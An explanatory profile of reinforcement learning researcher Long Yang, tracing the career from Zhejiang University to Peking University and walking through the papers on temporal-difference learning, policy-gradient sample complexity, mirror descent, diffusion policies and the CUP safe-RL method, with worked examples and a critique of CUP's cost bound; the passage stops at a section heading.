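# Long Yang: from Zhejiang University to safe reinforcement learning research at Peking University

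## Who is Long Yang, and what career does the public record show?

Long Yang is a reinforcement learning researcher who earned a doctorate in computer science at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou in 2021 and then became a postdoctoral researcher at Peking University in Beijing. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent, such as a robot or a software program, by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Long Yang's best-known work is Constrained Update Projection (CUP), a 2022 method that trains an agent to earn reward while keeping a measured cost under a limit. The author database CSAuthors, in its entry *Long Yang*, lists at least 29 papers between 2018 and 2025. That total includes two versions each of CUP and a survey, so the number of separate works is closer to 27. Most are about RL or the mathematics of learning, and a few are about database indexes, recommendation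 systems and blockchain.

### Reward, cost and a limit

At each moment, a robot vacuum cleaner is in some state (its position, battery level and sensor readings) and takes an action, such as turning left. The reward could be the grams of dust it collects. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes those probabilities. Next to a chair leg, for instance, the vacuum might turn left 70% of the time and go straight the other 30%.

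*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, the conference paper on CUP by Yang, Ji and colleagues, uses the standard definitions. Ordinary RL aims to maximise J(π), the expected sum of rewards when the agent follows policy π. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward more the further off it is. With γ = 0.99, a gram of dust 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a gram now. J is an average over many possible runs because both the policy and the world involve chance.

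Two further quantities lead to the idea of advantage. V(s) is the expected total from state s onwards if the agent simply follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a in that state and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the vacuum cleaner is at the chair leg, and its current policy turns left 70% of the time and goes straight 30% of the time. It can expect 23 more grams of dust if it turns left and 13 if it goes straight, which averages to 20 under the policy. Turning left therefore has an advantage of +3, and going straight has an advantage of −7. Weighted by how often the policy takes each action, the two cancel out (0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7), as they must, because advantage is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's own average.

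Policy optimization uses this to improve the policy directly. The algorithm runs the current policy, estimates the advantages from the results, and adjusts the network's parameters along an estimated gradient of J, so that turning left becomes more likely and carrying on less likely. Then it repeats the process. The advantage estimates can be inaccurate because they come from a limited number of noisy runs, and they describe the old policy, which the update has just replaced. Much of Long Yang's research deals with one or the other of these difficulties.

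So far nothing stops the vacuum cleaner from ramming a vase if there is dust behind it. Safe RL adds a second signal, cost: say, 1 for every collision. Its usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the CUP paper credits to a 1999 work by Altman. Write Jc(π) for the expected discounted sum of costs under policy π, and b for the limit. The problem is then:

maximise J(π), subject to Jc(π) ≤ b

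In a simplified example without discounting, one policy collects 50 grams of dust per run with six collisions on average, a second collects 40 grams with two, and a third collects 30 grams with none. Ordinary RL picks the first. With b = 2, the CMDP rules out the first and picks the second, which collects more dust than the third. With b = 0, only the third is allowed. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a survey with Long Yang as second author, warns that a limit of zero or below can make the reward very poor.

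The limit applies to the average across runs, so a vacuum cleaner that meets a limit of two collisions may still have five in one run if it has fewer in others. Gu and colleagues describe stricter constraints, including one that requires total cost to stay under the limit with at least a given probability and others that apply at every step. They found that most CMDP methods nevertheless use cumulative cost. CUP, one of these methods, first improves the policy's reward and then moves the policy back towards the cost limit.

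### From Hangzhou to Beijing

The fullest account of Long Yang's career is a short profile, *Long Yang*, on the website of ZERO Lab, a research group at Peking University. According to the profile, Long Yang took a master's degree in Zhejiang University's School of Mathematical Sciences from 2014 to 2017, then a doctorate in its School of Computer Science and Technology from 2017 to 2021. The profile lists Markov decision processes, reinforcement learning and bandit algorithms (methods for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown) as interests.

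Long Yang's post at Peking University is a "Boya" postdoctoral position with Zhouchen Lin, who works on machine learning and computer vision. The university also uses "Boya" in the titles of more senior posts. It has Boya assistant professors, and Lin is a "Boya Distinguished Professor" and vice dean, according to ICNP26's *Zhouchen Lin* (2026), a conference biography.

This information may be out of date. A copy of the profile from 8 October 2025 listed Long Yang as a postdoc, and ZERO Lab's page still had the same wording on 8 March 2026. Such pages are often updated late, and by then Long Yang had been at Peking University for at least four years, a long time for a postdoc. However, no later post has turned up, so the evidence supports only "postdoctoral researcher as of March 2026".

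Paper affiliations date Long Yang's move to Peking University better than the profile does. *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the method, is dated 16 February 2022 and lists Long Yang at both the School of Artificial Intelligence at Peking University and the College of Computer Science and Technology at Zhejiang. According to a footnote, Long Yang did part of the work as a student at Zhejiang and "now is with Peking University". The move must therefore have come before that date, and presumably after the doctorate.

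The acronym stood for "Conservative Update Policy" in that version, and for "Constrained Update Projection" when the paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, at the end of 2022. Yaodong Yang of Peking University and Binbin Zhou had joined the author list, and Yu Zhang of the games company NetEase was no longer on it. Long Yang still had both affiliations. *Policy Representation via Diffusion Probability Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), from May 2023, lists only Peking University for him and has Lin as the last author.

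*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, gives Long Yang's most recent affiliation, which is different again: the State Key Lab of General Artificial Intelligence, within Peking University's School of Intelligence Science and Technology. The change probably reflects a new name or a reorganisation at the university rather than a new job, because Lin's affiliation changed in the same way between the two papers.

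### Who supervised the doctorate?

Gang Pan, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, probably supervised Long Yang there, but the evidence is indirect. The computer science bibliography dblp lists ten separate works by Long Yang up to the end of 2021, under the entry *Long Yang 0004*. Pan co-authored all ten and is always listed last, the place a senior researcher usually takes in this field. Pan was also the corresponding author of CUP at NeurIPS, after Long Yang had moved to Beijing, and the two have continued to publish together.

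It is reasonable to infer that Pan supervised Yang, but this is unconfirmed. Qian Zheng, another of Pan's regular co-authors, is on nine of the same ten works, so co-authorship alone cannot establish who the supervisor was. The ZERO Lab profile doesn't name a supervisor, and no thesis record or acknowledgement naming Pan has been found.

### Collaborators

Long Yang's co-authors fall roughly into an earlier group around Zhejiang University, which produced most of the safe RL methods, and a later group at Peking University, whose joint work with him leans towards theory.

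Jiaming Ji and Juntao Dai belong to the first. Both were at Zhejiang when they worked on CUP, and the NeurIPS paper lists Ji and Long Yang as equal contributors. Dai later led *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), with Ji, Long Yang, Zheng and Pan. Ji and Long Yang also worked on VOCE, a 2023 method for learning safe behaviour from previously collected data. Linrui Zhang of Tsinghua University, another co-author of CUP, led a rival approach in the same year, Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), with Long Yang as third author. P3O adds a penalty when the estimated cost exceeds the limit.

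Long Yang's main Peking University collaborators are Lin and Cong Fang. dblp lists all three on the 2023 diffusion paper and on a 2023 study of zeroth-order optimization, which means finding the best value of a function without access to its gradient. Fang and Long Yang also share a 2024 optimization paper. Lin is a co-author of the 2025 ICML paper on why models trained on small problems, such as adding short numbers, often fail on larger ones. The ZERO Lab profile lists only the ICML and zeroth-order papers under the lab's publications and does not mention Long Yang's work on safe RL.

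Shangding Gu, who was at the Technical University of Munich when the survey came out, belongs to neither group. Gu led the survey and a 2023 paper on safe RL for several robots at once, and Long Yang co-authored both.

Yaodong Yang, who shares Long Yang's surname and university, is a different person. He is an assistant professor at Peking University's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, according to the university's staff page *Yaodong Yang*, and leads the PKU Alignment and Interaction Lab (PAIR Lab), according to SCAI's profile *Yaodong YANG* (2023). He and Long Yang co-authored CUP, the multi-robot paper and the 2022 preprint of the survey, but dblp does not list Yaodong Yang as an author on the survey's 2024 journal version.

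ZERO Lab is the one group that lists Long Yang as a member, and the profile there names Lin as the professor. The best evidence that Long Yang belonged to the PAIR Lab is that Gu and colleagues put the two on a single affiliation line, "Institute for AI, Peking University & BIGAI" (BIGAI is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence). A shared affiliation doesn't establish membership in the lab, because an institute holds many groups.

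### Namesakes and public statements

The "0004" in the dblp entry is there because the database lists at least four other researchers called Long Yang. They work at Northwest A&F University, Xidian University, Shandong Agricultural University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, in fields ranging from communication networks to plant protection. There are also researchers with the two names reversed, such as Yang Long, a physicist at Tongji University who received a doctorate in 2020, only a year before Long Yang, and lists AI for science as a research interest. Software that compiles author pages from names alone could easily merge people like these, so it is safer to check a paper's affiliation or co-authors, or the ORCID that CSAuthors gives for this Long Yang, 0000-0001-7675-2194.

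Citations by surname can also be confusing. The CUP paper compares its method with "Yang et al." from 2020, an earlier safe RL method by Tsung-Yen Yang, a different researcher.

There is no personal statement from Long Yang on AI risk or governance to report. The ZERO Lab profile is a few lines long and contains no opinions, and the bibliographies list only research papers. The closest material is the reasoning at the start of co-authored work. Yang and colleagues motivated CUP with the examples of a robot that should not damage its own hardware beyond repair and a recommendation system that should not show people offensive items. The survey goes further, warning of "unacceptable catastrophes" if people deploy RL without attention to safety and calling RL safety one of the critical unsolved problems in AI safety. It has eight authors, with Gu first, so it is impossible to tell how much of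 it reflects Yang's own view.

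## What has Long Yang's work on policy optimization and learning theory shown?

Outside safe RL, most of Long Yang's papers are about learning from limited, noisy samples, specifically how many samples an algorithm needs and whether it reaches a useful result. Of the eight papers covered here, Long Yang is first author on the five earliest, from 2018 to May 2023, and second or third author on the other three.

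### Value estimation

Temporal-difference learning estimates the values V and Q by using later estimates to correct earlier ones. After each step, the algorithm moves its old estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and the discounted estimate for what comes next.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner is back at the chair leg. Two common algorithms estimate what comes next. Sarsa uses the value of the action the vacuum cleaner actually takes next, which is 23 for turning left or 13 for going straight. Expected Sarsa uses the policy's average, 20, which is less noisy but takes more computation. A parameter σ between 0 and 1 mixes the two estimates. With σ = 0.5 and a left turn, the result is 21.5.

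The σ parameter predates Long Yang's work. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced it in their RL textbook, and the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits De Asis and colleagues with unifying the multi-step methods. *A Unified Approach for Multi-step Temporal-Difference Learning with Eligibility Traces* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2018), on which Long Yang is first of five authors, added eligibility traces to the σ approach. An eligibility trace is a fading record of recent states and actions that lets one prediction error correct the estimates for all of them at once. A second parameter, λ, sets how slowly the record fades. At λ = 0, only the latest step gets a correction, while λ = 1 amounts to waiting for the run's actual total reward. The resulting algorithm, Q(σ, λ), includes two older algorithms as its extreme cases.

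The paper's theory is stronger than its experiments, but its proof of fast convergence covers only small values of λ. Yang and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges exponentially fast to the best possible values if λ is below (1 − γ)/2γ. With a discount factor of 0.99, that bound is about 0.005, which leaves almost no trace. They also proved that a step-by-step version eventually converges if it keeps visiting every state and action and its step sizes shrink suitably.

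In the main test, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. After 200 episodes, the average return was −143.7 with σ = 0.5, −144.0 with σ = 0 and −145.7 with σ = 1. Each 95% confidence interval is about eight points wide, so these differences are too small to support the abstract's claim that a mixture learns "significantly faster". In a separate test of prediction alone, errors were lowest with no mixing (σ = 0).

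The proofs, unlike the test with the car, assume a table with one entry per state and action. Larger problems need an approximation, such as a weighted sum of a few features, and that can go badly wrong when the agent learns about one policy from data that a different policy generated. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Gradient Expected Sarsa(λ)*, a paper for the AAAI conference in 2021 with Long Yang first of six authors, demonstrated this on a problem with two states. The data came from a policy that goes right half the time, while the policy under study always goes right. Each update from the textbook method multiplies one of the weights, on average, by

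1 + α(6γ − γλ − 5) / (2(1 − γλ))

where α is the step size. With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the factor is about 1.044, so after 100 updates the weight is on average about 75 times its starting value, and it keeps growing.

Yang and colleagues addressed this by rewriting the problem with a second set of weights. The algorithm adjusts the first set to lower an objective and the second to raise it, moving toward the point where neither adjustment can make further progress. They proved that with a suitable step size, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof covers weighted sums of fixed features, so it doesn't extend to neural networks. The algorithm also only evaluates a policy and doesn't improve it.

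### Why a zero gradient is not enough

Policy gradient methods do improve a policy, by climbing the expected reward J. They slow down as the slope flattens, and a flat spot need not be a peak. Take the function

f(x, y) = x² − y²

Its gradient is (2x, −2y), which is zero at the origin. Along the y-axis the origin is the highest point, but along the x-axis it is the lowest, so the surface is shaped like a saddle. An algorithm that starts exactly on the y-axis and climbs will stop at the origin, although any small step sideways would let it climb again.

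Most earlier guarantees for policy gradients covered only first-order stationary points, where the gradient's length is at most some small ε. The origin passes that test, and so would the bottom of a valley. Yang, Zheng and Pan (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Finding Second-Order Stationary Points*, also an AAAI 2021 paper with Long Yang first of three authors, required a second condition. It concerns the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the surface curves:

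‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ ε and λmax(∇²J(θ)) ≤ √(χε)

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, λmax is the largest eigenvalue (the strongest upward curvature in any direction), and χ limits how quickly the curvature can change. For f, the eigenvalues at the origin are 2 and −2. The positive eigenvalue means that f increases along the x-axis, so the origin fails for any small ε.

The condition rules out valley bottoms and clear saddles, but a point that meets it may still be a low peak with a higher one elsewhere. Finding the highest peak is NP-hard in the worst case, as Yang and colleagues noted, so a general guarantee can often promise only a local peak.

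They proved that the basic policy gradient method, REINFORCE, reaches such a point with high probability after about ε^(−9/2) sampled runs. The previous result, by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, required about ε^(−9) runs and applied to a modified algorithm. If ε is 0.1, the bound drops from a billion runs to roughly 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both figures are upper bounds, so real training may need far fewer runs.

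The proof divides all possible parameter settings into three regions. Where the slope is steep, an update raises the expected reward by at least a fixed amount on average. Near a saddle, the slope gives no useful direction, but noise in the gradient estimate moves the policy off the saddle and uphill, as long as some of the noise points along the upward curve. Because expected reward has a ceiling, these gains can't continue forever, and the policy must eventually reach the third region, around a local peak. It then stays there for a long time with high probability. Most of the improvement over the earlier proof comes from the saddle region, where Yang and colleagues needed at most about ε^(−1/2) steps to guarantee a gain, compared with about ε^(−5) before.

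The result depends on a strong assumption, that every setting has a steep slope, a clear upward curve or a nearby, well-rounded peak. The assumption fails on plateaus, where slope and curvature are both close to zero, and neural network policies are not guaranteed to avoid them. The paper's example is a three-state problem with a saddle like the one above. The authors noted that their rate was "still far" from the best first-order rate, ε^(−3).

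### Mirror descent

*Policy Optimization with Stochastic Mirror Descent* (AAAI 2022) addresses that faster first-order rate. Long Yang is the first of its seven authors and shares equal credit with Yu Zhang.

Ordinary gradient methods treat a step of a given length the same way in every direction. Mirror descent lets the designer choose how to measure the step. Given a gradient estimate g, the new parameters are the θ that minimises

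−⟨g, θ⟩ + (1/α) D(θ, θ_old)

The first term favours moving along the gradient, and the second is a charge for moving away from the old parameters. The distance D comes from a convex function ψ, called the mirror map:

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ⟨∇ψ(y), x − y⟩

If ψ is half the squared length, D is half the squared distance and the update is the ordinary policy gradient. With another choice of ψ, D is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

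The effect is easiest to see in a related version that measures the distance between the policies themselves. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) gives the solution, which multiplies each action's old probability by exp(Q/c), where c is the weight on the KL penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For the vacuum cleaner at the chair leg, c = 10 raises the chance of turning left from 70% to 86%, while c = 100 raises it only to 72%. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) uses the same framework, so this line of research is still active.

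Noise is a problem here too. Yang and colleagues showed that if each update uses a single run, the standard bound on the error never drops below a fixed level, whatever the step size. The standard analysis therefore can't guarantee that the method succeeds, though it still might, and they left the general question open. Their first fix, MPO, averages the latest gradient with all the earlier ones, which makes the bound shrink towards zero.

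The second, VRMPO, reduces the noise more cleverly. It starts with an accurate gradient estimate from a large batch of runs. At each later step it collects a small batch, computes the gradient on those runs under both the new and the previous parameters, and adds the difference to its running estimate. When a run's reward is high by chance, it inflates both gradients by similar amounts, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the noise. After a number of steps, it starts again with a new large batch.

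Yang and colleagues proved that VRMPO needs on the order of ε^(−3) runs to reach a first-order stationary point, compared with ε^(−4) for REINFORCE. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 runs instead of 10,000. Two earlier methods had already reached this rate, the best known at the time. Yang and colleagues present VRMPO as new because it uses a simpler estimator than one of them and weaker assumptions than the other. *Bregman Gradient Policy Optimization* (2022), a rival paper, also lists VRMPO at the ε^(−3) rate.

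VRMPO's weaker assumptions call for some caution. The method samples its small batch from the new policy, so its estimate of the previous policy's gradient is slightly biased. Some competing methods correct for this by reweighting the runs, which requires an extra assumption to limit the weights. VRMPO avoids that assumption by not reweighting, but this leaves the bias uncorrected. The bias from one update should be small because the two policies are close, but it could build up between large batches.

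VRMPO also did well in experiments, if less uniformly than the abstract suggests. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), an earlier preprint with the same title and a slightly different author list, compared it with four established algorithms on six simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds each. These are the best average returns during training:

| Task | VRMPO | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|
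| HalfCheetah | 16,096 | 11,781 (TD3) |
| Hopper | 3,751 | 3,610 (PPO) |
| Inverted double pendulum | 9,360 | 9,248 (TD3) |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 (three tied) |
| Walker2d | 5,252 | 5,795 (DDPG) |
| Reacher | −0.49 | −0.44 (PPO) |

The only large win is on HalfCheetah. The scores record each algorithm's peak, which reveals little about how steadily it learned, and the preprint's learning curves show the spread of only the best three runs. Yang and colleagues also tried 13 distance measures on three simpler tasks, and the ordinary one was never the best. With 12 alternatives tested, this is weak evidence for any particular one.

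VRMPO's guarantee has not been combined with the second-order result. VRMPO needs fewer samples to reach a flat spot, but that spot could be a saddle point. Yang and colleagues suggested second-order guarantees for variance-reduced methods such as VRMPO as future work.

### Wider subjects at Peking University

After the move to Beijing, Long Yang's research expanded from how to update a policy to include what kind of policy an agent can have, which is the subject of the 2023 diffusion paper. Long Yang is the first of the paper's nine authors, with equal credit to Zhixiong Huang. dblp lists the paper only as a preprint.

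When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, many algorithms draw them from a bell curve. A bell curve has only one peak. If a robot could pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a curve centred between those options makes steering straight at the obstacle the most likely action. Yang and colleagues illustrated the problem with four equally good goals placed around a starting point. Their diffusion policy headed for all four, while three standard algorithms failed to capture this pattern.

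A diffusion policy learns by adding random noise to known actions and training a network to predict the noise. To choose an action, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, in up to 100 steps in this paper. On its own, this only imitates the actions in the training data. The paper's algorithm, DIPO, therefore improves the data first. It nudges each stored action in the direction that raises its estimated value,

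a ← a + η ∇Q(s, a)

with the gradient taken over actions and η as the step size, and then trains the diffusion policy to imitate the nudged actions.

Yang and colleagues proved that the policy closely matches whatever it imitates if the network predicts the noise well and the steps are small and numerous enough. The theorem doesn't show that the nudging raises reward, so the evidence for that is experimental. DIPO had the best score on all five simulated tasks, with five seeds each. It learned much faster than the other methods on two tasks, but its final reward on the other three was similar to theirs. More denoising steps didn't always help. The best number was 100 on three tasks, 50 on Hopper and 20 on Walker2d. Each step needs another pass through the network, and *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* avoids the repeated passes with a policy that generates an action in one step, trained by mirror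 descent.

A zeroth-order optimization algorithm has no gradient and can only try inputs and compare the outputs. With a million parameters, checking each one separately takes about a million trials per step, and in most theory the number of trials grew in proportion to the number of parameters. In *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023) replaced the number of parameters with a measure of the function's total curvature. The measure is the sum of the Hessian's singular values (the strength of the curvature in each direction), each raised to a power α, taken at the point where that sum is largest. If the function curves in only ten of a million directions, each with strength 1, the measure is ten.

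Under suitable conditions, the main part of the computation required no longer depends on the number of parameters. This helps explain why such methods work in practice on problems where the older theory predicted failure. In *DPZero*, Zhang et al. (2023) found a similar pattern for a private version meant for large language models, where avoiding gradients saves memory. The zeroth-order paper appeared at the learning theory conference COLT, with Pengyun Yue as first author and Long Yang as second of four.

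Long Yang is also second of four authors, after Yang Chen, on the 2025 ICML paper about training on small problems and testing on large ones. Chen and colleagues measured a problem's size by its number of dimensions, and proved that generalizing from small problems to large ones is impossible without a suitable inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference among the rules that fit the training data. For example, suppose that every input is +1 or −1, and that the third input is always +1 during training. The rules "answer x₁" and "answer x₁ times x₃" then agree on every training example, however many there are, but give opposite answers when x₃ is −1.

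For functions of this kind, Chen and colleagues showed that networks trained by gradient descent learn the simplest rule that fits the data, and that what counts as simplest depends on the architecture. A network therefore succeeds on larger problems only if the true rule is also simple by that measure. They used this to explain why writing out intermediate steps, which changes the structure of the problem, helps language models handle longer problems. They also designed RPE-Square, a new way to give a model each symbol's position in a sequence.

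Long Yang's most recent journal paper, *Off-OAB* (2024), returns to noisy policy gradients. It appeared in an IEEE journal in October 2025, with Wenjia Meng as first author and Yang as third of five. It concerns baselines, quantities that an algorithm subtracts from its reward estimates to reduce noise. The standard example is V, which is subtracted from Q to get the advantage. In the mirror descent paper, Yang and colleagues called a good baseline "troublesome" to design. Off-OAB learns from data that other policies generated, and its baseline depends on the action as well as the state. In experiments, it reached the same returns in fewer steps than a version with a state-only baseline, and it had higher final returns than the version with no baseline in six tasks.

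## How do the safe RL methods keep an agent within a cost limit?

A safe RL algorithm has to predict how an update will change both reward and cost, using only data from the policy it is about to replace. If it underestimates the cost, the agent can break the limit before the algorithm detects the error. CUP and Long Yang's other safe RL methods handle that risk in different ways.

### CUP's forerunners

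CUP builds on Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017. CPO works with surrogate functions, quantities computed from the current policy's data that stand in for the reward or cost of a new policy. Each update tries to solve this problem:

maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to Jc(π_old) + E[Ac(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ b, and average KL divergence from π_old ≤ δ

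Ac is the cost advantage, the advantage calculated from cost instead of reward, so a positive value means extra cost. The expectations use states the old policy visited and actions the new policy would choose there. The KL limit δ keeps the two policies close, because the old policy's states poorly represent those a very different policy would visit.

With a neural network, this problem is non-convex and has no direct formula for the best point. CPO therefore solves a simpler, convex problem by replacing the reward and cost surrogates with linear functions and the KL divergence with a quadratic function.

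Yang and colleagues objected to this on two grounds, accuracy and computation. No theory showed how far the simplified problem was from the original. Suppose the true cost after a step of size x is 20 + 4x + x², and the limit is 25. The straight-line version, 20 + 4x, allows a step of 1.25, but the true cost there is about 26.6. CPO's solution also involves the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter of the policy, so a small network with 10,000 parameters has a matrix with 100 million entries. CPO uses an iterative method to avoid writing out the inverse, but each update still takes a lot of computation.

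Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), which Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues published in 2020, first updates the policy to improve the reward and then moves it back to the nearest point that meets the cost limit. CUP keeps these two steps but drops the convex approximations, so it can use the ordinary gradient methods that train most neural networks. Long Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier method, FOCOPS, published in 2020 by Yiming Zhang, Quan Vuong and Keith Ross, also avoids these approximations. The main novelty they claim for CUP is a theoretical bound that covers a popular way of estimating the advantage.

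### The advantage estimate and the bound

That estimate is the generalized advantage estimator (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2016. It starts from the one-step prediction errors of temporal-difference learning:

δ_t = r_{t+1} + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

GAE adds up these errors from the current step onwards, with shrinking weights:

A_GAE = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

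Suppose the vacuum cleaner turns left and the next three errors are 2, −1 and 4. With γ = 0.99, the estimate is 2 at λ = 0, about 4.6 at λ = 0.95 and about 4.9 at λ = 1. The estimate at λ = 0 relies entirely on the learned value function V, so any mistake in V biases it. Setting λ to 1 removes that bias by using the rewards that actually followed, but adds the noise of the whole run. The CUP experiments used λ = 0.95.

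Yang and colleagues derived a lower limit on how much a new policy π′ improves on an old policy π, stated in terms of GAE:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ E[A_GAE(s, a) − 2ιε·D(π, π′)] / (1 − γ̃)

where

γ̃ = γ(1 − λ) / (1 − γλ)

ι = γ̃(γλ(|S| − 1) + 1) / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γλ))

The first term inside the brackets is the estimated gain. The second is an allowance for error, which grows as the policies become more different. D is half the total change in the action probabilities, so raising the probability of going left from 70% to 80% gives D = 0.1. The number ε is the largest average prediction error in any state, and |S| is the number of states. For cost, the same formula with the allowance added instead of subtracted gives an upper limit.

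Setting λ = 0 gives back CPO's bound. In that case γ̃ equals γ, the term with |S| disappears and ι becomes γ/(1 − γ), which leaves:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ E[A(s, a) − 2γε·D(π, π′)/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

Earlier methods, including FOCOPS, had used GAE in experiments, and Yang and colleagues say their bound partly explains why that worked.

### Step one: improve the reward

The allowance for error suggests an algorithm: raise the estimated gain, but charge for moving away from the old policy. CUP's first step looks for the policy that maximises

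E[A_GAE(s, a)] − α√KL(π_old, π)

The square root comes from a standard inequality that converts D into KL divergence. At the chair leg, the old policy turns left 70% of the time, with advantages of +3 for left and −7 for straight on. With α = 5, the best new policy turns left about 82% of the time. With α = 7, it is best to keep the old policy, because the penalty for even a tiny change to the policy is larger than the gain.

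The appendix replaces this penalty with clipping, a technique from the widely used algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Clipping removes any extra benefit from changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion. If that proportion is 20%, the algorithm gains nothing more by raising a 70% probability above 84%. The paper is unclear about which version produced its main results, since its list of settings gives no clipping value for CUP.

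### Step two: return to the limit

The first step ignores cost, so the intermediate policy may be unsafe. The second step looks for the policy closest to it that satisfies

Jc(π_old) + E[Ac_GAE(s, a)] / (1 − γ̃) + β√KL(π_old, π) ≤ b

The first two terms estimate the new policy's cost, and the third is a safety margin that widens as the policy changes.

To solve this, CUP minimises the distance from the intermediate policy plus the estimated excess cost multiplied by a weight ν. Suppose the old policy drove past the vase half the time, and step one raised this to 80% because of the dust there. Driving past has a cost advantage of +0.2 and turning away has −0.2. Under the paper's pseudocode, which leaves out the β term, a weight of zero keeps the chance of driving past at 80%, a weight of 0.1 lowers it to about 76%, and a weight of 0.5 lowers it to about 50%.

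The price, known as a Lagrange multiplier, adjusts itself during training:

ν_next = max(0, ν + η(Jc − b))

With a cost limit of 25, a step size η of 0.01 and a current penalty weight of 0.50, a measured cost of 30 raises the weight to 0.50 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.55. If the cost then falls to 20, the weight returns to 0.50. The agent is under the limit but is still penalized at the original weight, and it would take ten more updates at a cost of 20 to bring the weight down to zero. In the CUP experiments, the weight started at 0 and could not go above 2.

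This rule uses the old policy's cost. An exact version would also include the predicted change in cost under the new policy, which Yang and colleagues leave out because they say it is close to zero when updates are small. They criticise ordinary Lagrangian methods, which multiply cost by a Lagrange multiplier and subtract it directly from reward, because policies produced during training can break the limit. CUP uses the multiplier only in its second step, but adjusts it just as gradually, so its policies can break the limit too.

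### What the guarantee promises

Yang and colleagues' Theorem 2 sets a ceiling on the cost of the policy that comes out of the two steps:

Jc(π_new) ≤ b + ιβε√(2χ) / (1 − γ̃)

Here χ is the average KL divergence between the old policy and the intermediate one. A matching formula limits how far the reward can fall. The ceiling is above b, so the new policy can still exceed the cost limit, but only by a bounded amount. The proof assumes the old policy already meets the limit, which an untrained agent may not do.

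How much protection this gives depends on ι. The paper gives no values for it, but they follow directly from the formula. These are for γ = 0.99:

| λ | Number of states | ι | ι / (1 − γ̃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 99 | 9,900 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 790 | 4,700 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 78,000 | 466,000 |
| 0.95 | 1,000,000 | 78 million | 466 million |

The last column gives the factor that multiplies βε√(2χ) in the theorem. With λ = 0.95, this factor is larger than CPO's 9,900 for any problem with more than 21 states. The simulated robots in the CUP experiments have continuous positions and speeds, so they have infinitely many states, which makes the ceiling infinite.

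Even with the smaller constants, the theorem offers little protection. With λ = 0, β = 1, ε = 0.1, χ = 0.02 and a cost limit of 25, it guarantees a cost of no more than 223. But if the vacuum cleaner can have at most one collision per step, its discounted cost can't exceed 100 under any policy, so the guarantee rules out no policy. With λ = 0.95 and 1,000 states, the guaranteed bound is about 9,300.

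The role of β in the theorem is also doubtful. In the formula, a smaller β means a smaller violation, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the violation disappears as β approaches zero. Yet in step two β is a safety margin, and reducing it lets the algorithm accept riskier policies. The discrepancy comes from the proof, which replaces a constant 2 in the earlier cost bound with β without explaining why. If the constant stays, the ceiling is the one the formula gives for β = 1, so reducing β would not reduce the violation, though smaller updates still would.

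The cost bound fails at λ = 1, a value that the paper allows. Suppose the vacuum cleaner enters the room with the vase half the time and, once there, hits the vase half the time, for an average of 0.25 collisions. A new policy that always enters and always hits the vase raises the average by 0.75. At λ = 1 the allowance for error is zero, and the formula limits the rise to 0.25 (ignoring a little discounting) because it includes the extra visits to the room but not the higher chance of a collision there. At λ = 0.95, the setting Yang and colleagues used, the allowance is huge and covers the gap in this example, so the practical problem is that the bound is loose.

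In principle, a large enough β would prevent all violations. With λ = 0 and ε = 0.1, β would have to be about 1,400. Even a tiny update, with a KL divergence of 0.0001, would then need a safety margin of 14, more than half the limit of 25. The theoretical value of α is just as impractical. It would be more than 400 at the chair leg, and anything above about 6.5 stops the policy from moving.

The penalty weights are therefore tuned in practice. Yang and colleagues tried several values of α and reported stable results. The bound explains the algorithm's form, but evidence that the algorithm is safe has to come from experiments.

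### Penalties and faster corrections

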